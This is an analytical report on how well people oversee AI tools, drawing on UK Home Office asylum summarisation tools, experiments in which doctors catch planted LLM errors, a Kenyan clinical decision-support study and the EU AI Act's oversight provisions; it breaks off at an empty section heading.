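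The Asylum Policy Search tool (APS) answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in a country by finding and summarising passages in the Home Office's country reports. Its answers include references, and caseworkers must still open the full report. In a separate pilot, it saved an average of 37 minutes of research per case. Of the 39 users who answered a survey, 79% were confident that its answers matched the reports and 5% were not. All caseworkers have had access to APS since July 2025.

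Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the result of a six-month investigation, reports that both tools run on GPT-4o. Consult's transparency record lists the same 2024 model.

In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament from April 2026, Norris (2026), then the minister responsible, said that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. But Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, report that caseworkers do not have to verify the tools' output against the source. Both statements can be true, because a caseworker can read the whole transcript without comparing it with the summary. The Home Office has published no operating procedure that would make clear what it expects.

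### The 2024 pilot

The ACS pilot ran in two offices over two eight-week phases. Sixty caseworkers used the summaries in the first phase and 45 in the second, and each phase had a comparison group of 15. The caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% for being inaccurate or lacking information, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. Six of the 26 survey respondents (23%) said they were not fully confident in the remaining summaries. The Home Office left out the second phase's survey, which only six people answered.

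Caseworkers with a summary spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing each transcript than the comparison group. The comparison group must have taken about 72 minutes (23 ÷ 0.32) and the test group about 49. The caseworkers recorded their own times, which don't include the time specialists spent reading the summaries.

The Home Office also reviewed a sample of decisions from each group and found that a similar proportion met its standards. It concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed decisions, but the pilot was too small to rule out a fairly large effect. If half the decisions had met the standard, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been about 11 percentage points, even if assessors had reviewed every logged case.

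A bigger problem with applying this result to the rollout is that specialists had already removed the summaries they considered flawed, so the pilot could not show how caseworkers would fare with unscreened ones. The Home Office recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout and monitoring its accuracy afterwards. When an MP asked about error rates in April 2026, a week before ACS went live, Norris gave the pilot's figures of 9% and 23%.

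### The checks after the rollout

*Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, an article by the immigration law network EIN, reports that specialists checked 203 ACS summaries between April and July, about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases, and that 45 of the 203 failed.

The figure of 203 checked summaries comes from the Home Office, but the total of 70,000 is an outside estimate. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, explains that it is an average of 17,515 cases a month multiplied by four months. The estimate is probably too high. ACS became operational only on 27 April, so it ran for about three months of that period. The Home Office may also have counted cases that didn't need a new summary, since fewer than 50,000 people's cases were in the queue for a first decision in November 2025. If ACS produced 20,000 summaries,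 specialists checked about 1% of them.

How the specialists chose the 203 summaries is not public. Open Rights Group calls the exercise "dip sampling", which suggests a casual selection, and says that the Home Office refused to explain how it tests the tools for quality assurance. The failure rate among all summaries would be lower than in the sample if the specialists favoured difficult cases, and higher if they favoured easy ones.

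According to the Home Office, a summary fails if a specialist finds it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores it 2 or less for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the interview. Relevance, another of the marking form's five criteria, covers whether the summary omits the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. A specialist could still reject a summary with a serious gap as not useful. However, a summary that gives a good general idea of the claim but omits an applicant's second arrest could pass.

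If the sample was random, the 95% interval for the failure rate is:

45 ÷ 203 = 22.2%

standard error = √(0.222 × 0.778 ÷ 203) = 2.9 percentage points

22.2 ± 1.96 × 2.9 = roughly 17% to 28%

Specialists passed 139 summaries and failed 45, but the other 19 have no reported result. If all 19 had failed, the failure rate would be 32%.

Summaries that fail the first review or that someone flags go to specialists for a second review. The specialists reviewed 56 and failed 30. If all 45 first-stage failures were among the 56, the other 11 had only been flagged. Open Rights Group divides the 30 by the full sample to get a second failure rate of 15%. This may be the better estimate if the second review overrides the first, but the Home Office has not made clear whether it does. The interval around the 15% would be about 10% to 20%.

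| | 2024 pilot | April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that specialists read | All | 203, perhaps 0.3% to 1% |
| Summaries that specialists rejected | 9% | 22% at first review, 15% counting only second-review failures |
| Could missing information alone lead to rejection? | Yes | Not through the relevance score |
| What happened to the other summaries? | Caseworkers used them after a check | Caseworkers could use them without a check |

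Open Rights Group describes both recent rates as significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. That comparison is uncertain because the Home Office changed the test. The test now counts usefulness, which could raise the failure rate, and gives less weight to missing facts, which could lower it. Chance could also explain part of the difference between 9% and 15%, given the sample sizes. The figures give the Home Office no reason to think the tool has improved enough to drop the full check, though they don't prove that it got worse.

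### Errors outside the sample

A sample of 203 summaries is large enough to show that failures are common, but specialists could correct at most the 45 failures they found in it. If 22% of all summaries would fail, there were about 4,400 failures among 20,000 summaries, or about 15,500 among 70,000. Even if specialists recognised every bad summary they read, they found at most about one failure in a hundred.

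The pilot's check also estimated an error rate, but it was mainly valuable because it kept the summaries that specialists rejected from reaching caseworkers. Checking a sample after rollout can help the Home Office decide whether to change the prompt, replace the model or suspend the tool, but it can't protect an applicant whose summary was not in the sample.

Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox. Illingworth found that it received seven reports in four months. People often don't report problems, so caseworkers may have noticed more errors than they reported. But if they had reported even one in a hundred of the failures estimated above, the inbox would have received at least 44 reports. The Home Office can't tell from the inbox whether caseworkers noticed many errors and relied on the transcript instead, or noticed very few.

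The Home Office has other checks on asylum decisions, which Norris cited in defence of the tool. Assessors regularly review interviews and decisions, including whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted. But Illingworth reports that this monthly check excludes the AI summary, so an assessor could find that a caseworker overlooked the second arrest without learning that the summary had left it out.

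### Saving time and reading the transcript

The Home Office's main defence is that ACS can't decide a claim, and that a trained caseworker does so after reading all the evidence. If caseworkers always read the full transcript carefully, an omission in the summary does limited harm, because they will find the missing fact themselves.

The Home Office promotes the tool for saving 23 minutes of the time spent reviewing transcripts. Illingworth slightly overstates the case in concluding that this saving exists only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. Caseworkers in the pilot still spent about 49 minutes on each transcript, which is long enough to read many of them in full. A summary can also save time by helping a caseworker know what to expect or remember an interview from several weeks earlier. Some participants described using it this way. Others saved little time because the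 summary had no references, so they had to search the transcript themselves.

Caseworkers could equally have saved time by skipping pages. The evaluation reports how long they spent but not what they read, so it can't show whether they read faster or read less. The Home Office interviewed 11 caseworkers to find out whether people relied too much on the tool, and none felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because a caseworker who never learned that the summary had left out a fact would not feel influenced by the omission.

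A caseworker who conducted the interview has a better chance of noticing an omission than one who takes over the file. It may be fairly common for the same person to conduct the interview and decide the claim. In a survey by the immigration inspectorate, 73% of caseworkers said that their unit always or often used this "interview-decide" model. But memory fades, and the average time between interview and decision has risen by 29% since April compared with the same period in 2025, according to EIN's account of the investigation. A caseworker who didn't conduct the interview, and who reads the summary and then looks up the passages that seem important, will have no reason to look for the second arrest.

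References to the transcript would help with false statements but not with omissions, and they might encourage people to read only the pages cited.

Reliably checking a summary for omissions takes longer than the tool saves. A specialist who read the transcript as thoroughly as the comparison group would spend about 72 minutes on it, while the tool saves 23 minutes. Better training wouldn't change that. ACS is safer as a reminder for a caseworker who has already read the transcript and is returning to write the decision than as an introduction to someone else's case, although that is where it could save the most reading.

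The Home Office could measure the risk by leaving facts out of the summaries in practice cases and counting how many caseworkers still took those facts into account. A comparison group would do the same cases without a summary. The results would be direct evidence for or against the claim that the caseworker is a safeguard.

### The caseworkers who have to catch the errors

*An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, describes the conditions in which caseworkers make these decisions. The inspection ran from June to December 2025, before the full rollout of ACS, so widespread use of the summaries did not cause the problems it found. However, those problems affect the caseworkers who now have to catch the tool's mistakes.

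Of the 252 caseworkers who answered the inspectors' survey, 84% said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and 2% said quality. Half said they did not regularly meet their targets, which managers had raised in July 2025. Caseworkers who are behind on their targets have a strong reason to rely on the AI summary alone.

Many caseworkers also lack the experience that would help them notice when something is missing. In 2023 the Home Office recruited more than 800 caseworkers without testing whether they had the skills the job requires. Staff were leaving at a rate of 42% a year, typically after about 11 months, and 44% of those surveyed had received no mentoring. The Home Office replied that turnover was lower than in 2021. Senior managers told inspectors that they valued quality and quantity equally and that the targets were achievable.

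The wider quality checks don't make up for this. The Home Office had reduced its routine sampling target from 3.5% of decisions to 2%. By the inspectors' count, 54% of the sampled decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory, against a target of 75%. In 6%, assessors thought the outcome was probably wrong or found a serious failure on matters such as safeguarding. In a separate exercise, the Home Office's own senior caseworkers examined 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 lacked sufficient evidence. The sample was small, but it is a reminder that a poor record of the facts can lead to a wrong grant as well as a wrong refusal.

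According to EIN's *Five reports by independent immigration inspector published*, the Home Office accepted all three of Tuckett's recommendations, which were to improve the working culture, give quality the same weight as productivity, and learn more from mistakes. Giving caseworkers more time would make the Home Office's defence of ACS more convincing, but it would also use up some of the time the tool is supposed to save.

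### The applicant as an unused reviewer

The applicant knows what the interview covered and would not need to read 50 pages to notice that the second arrest was missing from the summary. The Home Office makes the transcript and recording available to applicants or their lawyers, but it doesn't show them the summary or tell them that one exists. Illingworth quotes Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris as minister, confirming in August 2026 that applicants "are not specifically told AI has been used in the consideration of their claim".

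The barristers argued in March 2026 that this is likely to be unlawful. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* quotes their view that fairness entitles applicants to know how the Home Office uses AI in their claims and to receive the summaries. They consider this especially important for ACS because it condenses the applicant's own testimony, which the applicant is "well-placed to correct". They also warn that a caseworker who relies on a faulty summary may fail to consider relevant evidence, which could open the decision to challenge. The opinion is advice to a campaign group, not a court ruling, but its point that applicants are well placed to correct the summaries does not depend on how a court would rule.

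The Home Office replies that it has never given applicants such details. Norris told Parliament that it releases no information about "process and/or tooling", and that adding AI has not changed this. The comparison has some merit, since a caseworker's private notes can also contain mistakes. But caseworkers normally make notes after hearing or reading the evidence, whereas with ACS they can receive the summary first and may never have heard the applicant speak.

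Many applicants would need the summary translated before they could check it, and a lawyer might be better at recognising which missing facts matter legally. The Home Office might also worry that applicants would use the chance to improve their stories. It could limit that by accepting corrections to the summary only where the applicant or lawyer can point to a passage in the transcript. The caseworker would then check a page or two instead of searching the whole document. New evidence could go through the usual process.

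Review by applicants would mostly correct errors that hurt them, because an applicant has no reason to report that the summary omits a contradiction in her account. Caseworkers would still need to read the transcript to find errors that help applicants.

At present, an applicant can usually challenge the result of an error only after a refusal, by appealing to a tribunal. The refusal letter may show that the caseworker overlooked something, but the applicant won't know whether the summary was the cause. She also has to wait for the decision and find grounds for an appeal, when correcting the error before the decision might have taken a few minutes.

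### Outside inspection

According to Open Rights Group, nobody had independently inspected either tool by October 2026. Tuckett's report on asylum casework has one paragraph on AI, and none of its three recommendations concerns AI. The report describes the use of AI as in its infancy and the effectiveness and reliability of APS as varied. Only six of the caseworkers surveyed had used ACS. Inspectors also found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with this.

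The inspectorate, ICIBI, lists 12 new inspections in its plan for 2026–27, on subjects such as staff skills and foreign offenders, but none specifically on the AI tools. One will examine how the Home Office reviews refusals before an appeal. Inspectors could find cases in which a caseworker missed something in the transcript, but only if they also obtain the AI summary and compare the two. Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to ask the inspectorate for a dedicated inspection and to suspend both tools in the meantime.

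Every asylum caseworker already has the tools, but the Home Office plans no independent audit because it says they are "still in early deployment and iteration". It has also reduced some of its own checks. Norris said in April that specialists were still testing APS, but Turley confirmed in August that this testing had stopped.

Outsiders have had little success in getting the evidence they need to judge the pilots. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the Home Office could withhold information about its evaluation of the pilots, partly because the information concerned the development of government policy. The Home Office could release the blank marking form, the sampling method and the number of summaries produced without revealing anything about an individual applicant. An outside statistician could use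 these to work out what the 45 failures imply for the unchecked summaries.

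## Doctors checking AI drafts and advice

Medical researchers have measured how often doctors catch a model's errors by planting errors in its drafts or advice and recording what the doctors do with them. The consultation teams, X and the Home Office have no such detection rate. Nobody has tested asylum caseworkers, for example, by deliberately leaving facts out of the summaries they read and counting how many omissions they notice.

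### Draft replies to patients

Many patients can write to their doctor through an online portal, and some clinics have a language model draft the reply. The doctor reads the draft, makes any necessary changes and sends it. Biro and colleagues simulated this work with primary care doctors in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). Some of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

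PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the paper for clinicians, reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. The detection rate was therefore about 33%, even though the doctors reviewed every draft. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors. If that range is the number of doctors who failed on each error, about 20 took part (14 ÷ ⅔ = 21). With so few doctors, the true detection rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, but even then most of the faulty replies would have reached a patient.

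Doctors in real clinics seem less willing to use the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the live pilots, doctors used few of the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing first. An unused draft can't hurt anyone, so the harm in practice may be smaller than the simulation suggests. But an edited draft can still contain errors. The drafts were usually longer than doctors' own replies, and a doctor who cuts one in half may leave a wrong dose in the rest. Researchers often measured edits by how much text had changed, so they would count this as a thorough revision even though the error remained.

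### Diagnostic advice with planted errors

Doctors who ask a model for a diagnosis still have to write their own answer, which ought to prompt more thought than reviewing a draft they can send unchanged. Qazi and colleagues tested this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. Half the doctors received error-free recommendations, while the rest received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three other doctors, who didn't know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnostic reasoning.

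The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. For the doctors' first-choice diagnosis alone, it was 18. These are averages over all six cases, although only three contained bad advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the whole loss fell on the altered cases:

14 × 6 ÷ 3 = 28 points

Automation bias explains only part of this difference. The control group had correct advice on every case, so a doctor in the other group who spotted every planted error would still have had to solve three cases without help. A third group with no AI would have made it possible to separate the harm done by bad advice from the loss of good advice. But consulting the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants did, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably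 larger than the average effect.

Training didn't fully protect the doctors, all 44 of whom had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. The course may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

The evidence is mixed on whether experience protects doctors from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of moderately experienced readers from 81.3% to 24.8%, almost as bad as the result for beginners. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, studied 153 primary care doctors and 623 lay people who diagnosed skin conditions with AI help. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the version published in August 2026, reports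 that the doctors' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong and gave a convincing explanation. Lay people's accuracy fell by about 21%, and medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. The mammogram readers may have been more easily misled because they had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

### What the experiments leave out

Half the advice in the flawed group was wrong. A model that a hospital would buy is wrong much less often, and a doctor who has read a hundred good drafts has little reason to check the next one closely. Detection rates in practice could therefore be lower than the measured ones. They could also be higher, because a doctor in a clinic can go beyond the information in a written case by questioning the patient again, ordering a test or remembering last month's visit.

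Time pressure is different too. Seventy-five minutes for six cases is 12.5 minutes each, with no patient in the room and no interruptions. In the Kenyan clinics described below, the median consultation took 11 minutes, including the time spent talking to the patient.

Most of these experiments last a single session, in which the model's reliability stays the same. A real system can get worse after an update or a change in the patients it is used for. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* tested whether physicians notice. The system's reliability declined over four blocks of cases, and afterwards only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned it. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed it become less reliable. Half the participants made their own diagnoses before seeing the system's. Their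 confidence in those first diagnoses fell as the system got worse, although their accuracy didn't, so they seem to have blamed themselves for some of their disagreements with the system.

### Making the doctor answer first

Researchers have tested blind review, a form of cognitive forcing, as a remedy for anchoring. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews the research on cognitive forcing measures and finds that they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But three of them failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatry, especially among participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

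The skin study supports having people form their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. Columbia DBMI reports that even doctors deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first, and deferred most when a language model's explanation came with it.

A trial with 70 American doctors seems to support having doctors read a model's analysis before they write their own. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had some doctors read GPT-4's analysis of a case first and others write their own answer first. In both groups, the model then compared the two analyses and criticised each. Doctors who read the model's analysis first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who read the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

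These results are compatible, because nobody planted errors in the American trial and the model alone scored 87%. Deferring to such accurate advice raises the average score. Answering before seeing the model's advice protects doctors from wrong advice, but it can also make them slower to accept correct advice, so its value depends on how often the model is wrong.

The American trial also found that when doctors answered first, the model could see their answers and tended to repeat them, a problem that a hospital could easily miss. In a sample of 29 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list 48% of the time. When the model went first, the figure was 3%. Doctors who read a list that repeats their diagnoses will take it as confirmation. The software should therefore hide the doctor's answer from the model until the model has produced its own.

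### Sources, explanations and warnings

Showing sources makes doctors more willing to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered 736 questions between them, with and without a model's answer and its citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. When at least one citation seemed to support the model's answer, doctors adopted correct advice 77% of the time instead of 34%, but resisted incorrect advice 35% of the time instead of 92%.

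If the citations caused both changes, we can work out when they are worth having. Take the cases in which the doctor and the model disagree and one of them is right, and let *p* be the share in which it is the model. Citations gain 43 points on those cases and lose 57 on the rest, so they help when:

43*p* > 57(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.57

The model would have to be right in at least 57% of such disagreements. But the doctors themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, and a doctor already convinced by the answer may have judged its sources more generously. In that case, some of the difference would have existed without any citations.

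Explanations have a similar weakness. *From model failure to system harm* describes a study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Following a link to the exact line of a lab report takes less effort than that, but checking three paragraphs of plausible reasoning probably doesn't.

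Warnings about particular answers worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design of the Pakistani trial with 72 trained doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each score was the average of ratings by three language models from other families. According to the trial's abstract, doctors given this extra information scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

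This is the most direct evidence so far that a remedy works on seeded errors, though the trial can't show which of the two cues helped. The traffic light may also work less well outside the experiment, because people had inserted the errors and the other models had no particular reason to share them. Models often learn from similar text, and if all four make the same natural mistake, the doctor sees a reassuring green light beside it.

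Warnings can also flag omissions. OmitEHR, a tool built by Lin and colleagues, lists facts from a patient's record that a clinical summary may have left out. Two doctors separately reviewed its top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries of hospital stays. At least one doctor judged 141 of the 250 suggestions to be meaningful omissions, and both did for 71. For 24 of the 25 summaries, the list included at least one omission that both confirmed. Reading ten suggestions is far quicker than rereading a patient's record, but the evaluation didn't measure how many of these omissions doctors would have found without the list. The doctors disagreed about 70 suggestions, so some of the omissions that doctors "missed" in other experiments may reflect differences of opinion about what belongs in a summary.

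### A model that checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, clinicians treat patients and a language model checks their work for mistakes. Most patients see clinical officers, who practise independently after three years of academic training and a year's internship. An early version of the tool, AI Consult, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied a later version that runs in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the prescription, GPT-4o reads the notes so far and returns one of three alerts.

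| Alert | What the clinician sees | What the clinician has to do | Diagnosis errors when this was the final alert | Treatment errors when this was the final alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | A tick | Nothing | 20.5% | 33.6% |
| Yellow | A bell | Open it or ignore it | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Red | A pop-up | Read and acknowledge it, then change the decision or keep it | 46.2% | 68.1% |

The error rates come from doctors who later rated the visits. The colours help predict errors in diagnosis and treatment, but a third of the treatment plans that got a green tick still contained an error. For the choice of tests, error rates were about the same under all three colours.

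Penda gave the tool to 57 clinicians, and 49 colleagues worked without it. The comparison covered 39,849 visits in early 2025. A panel of 108 doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues also report that one diagnostic error was avoided for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error for every 13.9, which lets us recover the approximate rates:

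diagnosis: 1 ÷ 18.1 = 5.5 points, and 5.5 ÷ 0.160 = 35%, so errors fell from about 35% to 29% of visits

treatment: 1 ÷ 13.9 = 7.2 points, and 7.2 ÷ 0.127 = 57%, so errors fell from about 57% to 49%

This is a real improvement from a low starting point, but some of the gain may come from better record-keeping, because the raters saw only the notes and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. Two raters who assessed the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

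### Getting clinicians to respond to alerts

At first the alerts had little effect. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last alert in at least one category was red. It also ran the tool invisibly for the comparison group, so it knew which alerts those clinicians would have received. In the first weeks, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red. Clinicians who could see the alerts had to acknowledge the pop-ups, but they were just clicking through them.

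Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the alerts often arrived too late, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians were also writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. From March, colleagues at each clinic coached clinicians every week, and managers showed each clinician how their left-in-red rate compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% in the first month, which was not statistically significant, to 12.7% afterwards. The faster software probably explains some of the improvement. Coaching didn't work for everyone, as the clinicians who ignored the most alerts were getting worse again by the end.

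Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that started with a red alert also fell from 45% to 35%. They may have learned to avoid common mistakes, or learned what to write to avoid the alert. The independent ratings improved as well, so the second explanation is unlikely to account for the entire drop.

An alert is most useful when it sends the clinician back to the patient. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinician, Njeri, who heard a whoosh through the stethoscope when examining an infant and suspected a heart defect. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Njeri credited AI Consult with helping to catch what "I would have missed on any other day". Without the alert, Njeri might not have listened for the whoosh, which the model couldn't have heard itself.

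### Whether patients did better

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether AI Consult helps patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant.

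The trial's results don't rule out a modest benefit. If treatment failures fell by the same 12.7% as treatment errors had in the earlier study, the tool would prevent about 2.6 failures per 1,000 patients, which is within the trial's estimated range of 13 fewer failures to 1 more. Most patients in primary care recover within two weeks even when a reviewer would fault their treatment. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from the tool.

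Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 92% of the advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. Since clinicians rejected the advice in only 232 cases, they had followed at least some of it in at least 484 of the unjustified ones. This trial, unlike the earlier rollout, added no incentives to act on the alerts. The headline of NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) is fair if "decisions" means what clinicians recorded, since experts rated their diagnoses and treatment plans more highly, but most of the time clinicians still didn't make full use of good advice.

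### When a correction makes the answer worse

If clinicians often reject good advice, they may also spoil good answers when they review a model's work. In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that they will. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises the evidence. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but that adding a person lowered the AI's performance when the AI was better. Emanuel and his co-authors blame doctors' distrust of algorithms, even ones they know to be more accurate, and the loss of skills that go unused.

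A reviewer improves on a model only if they fix more wrong answers than they spoil right ones. If a doctor fixes one wrong answer in three, roughly the detection rate in the patient-message simulation, the number of right answers they spoil must be less than a third of the number the model got wrong.

| Share of the model's answers that are right | Share of right answers the doctor can spoil before review does net harm |
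|---|---|
| 60% | 22% |
| 90% | 3.7% |
| 98% | 0.7% |

As models improve, doctors can make fewer mistaken corrections before their review does more harm than good. Models have improved a great deal since most of these trials, so the last row matters more now.

The direct evidence that doctors make a model's answers worse is weaker than it first appears. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points above the unaided doctors. But the doctors could use the model however they liked, so many may never have obtained its best answer, let alone made it worse. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and had the model write out its full analysis. Doctors who read that analysis first, the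 closest these trials came to having doctors review a finished answer, scored 85% and the model scored 87%, a difference that was not statistically significant. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another trial, on managing patients' care, in which doctors improved with GPT-4 but did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In these trials, adding a doctor to a good model brought little measurable benefit, a more modest finding than the essay's.

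The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations and that some recent studies still found that doctors did as well as AI or better. Two of its authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. None of this refutes the argument, and hospitals should take the argument seriously for tasks where the model is clearly more accurate.

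Average accuracy is an incomplete measure of a reviewer, though, because it doesn't reflect how serious each error is. A doctor who slightly worsens ten harmless answers but stops one fatal prescription lowers the average and still helps the patients. Written cases also give the doctor and the model the same information, so the doctor can't overrule the model for the best reason, which is having information it lacks, such as what Njeri could hear through a stethoscope.

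## How the law assigns the role of human overseer

Doctors, caseworkers and consultation officials check a model's output because their employers ask them to. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 will soon require organisations to appoint someone for part of this work. The Act makes human oversight compulsory for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, and divides the duties between the provider, which supplies the system under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A public body that builds a tool on a bought-in model may be both, as Yorke points out in *Beyond accuracy* (2026).

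### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
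- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Each item describes something the overseer must be able to do, but none requires anyone to check how often the overseer does it. A provider could satisfy the fourth with a button that nobody presses. The second is also weak, because the trial with trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that knowing about automation bias doesn't prevent it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should require only awareness when system design and working conditions help cause the bias.

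According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses the system in decisions about them. It must suspend use if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. But the deployer is free to organise its own resources.

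The two articles specify a number of overseers only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

### Which uses count as high-risk

A system is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, or if it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and that a provider can't avoid the high-risk label simply by requiring human involvement.

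However, a provider can claim an exemption, based on its own judgement, for a listed system that performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders, or prepares material for someone else's assessment. A system that profiles people, for example by predicting their reliability or health, is never exempt.

The Commission has published examples for benefits in *Essential Services* and for asylum in *Migration, asylum and border control management*. They suggest the following answers for the kinds of tool described so far, if an organisation in the EU used them:

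| Use | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits digest that recommends an outcome | High-risk | It evaluates whether someone is eligible |
| Summary of medical reports for a benefits decision | Exempt | The case handler must review the relevant information in the reports |
| Neutral summary of an asylum interview | Exempt | It prepares the file without judging credibility or applying the law |
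| Search tool for country information | Probably exempt if the answers are general | Answers about one applicant's eligibility would influence the decision |
| Diagnostic advice for doctors | High-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment | It falls under product safety law |
| Analysis of consultation responses, or notes on social media posts | Probably not high-risk | Neither purpose is on the list |

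The exemption for summaries of medical reports depends on human review, but once a tool is exempt, Article 26 no longer requires the deployer to train the case handler or give her the necessary support. The Home Office also defends its asylum summaries on the grounds that a caseworker must read all the evidence. EU law doesn't bind the Home Office, but a ministry in an EU country could probably claim the exemption for a similar tool.

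The exemption also fits awkwardly with the rest of the Commission's reasoning. A tool that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" doesn't count as procedural, and one that organises an asylum file must not omit anything, yet a summary selects some facts and leaves out others. The asylum examples deny the exemption to a system that adds elements the applicant never mentioned, but they have no equivalent rule for a summary that omits her second arrest. The guidelines are still a draft, so the Commission could fix this by making the exemption depend on evidence that case handlers read the source.

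### When the duties begin

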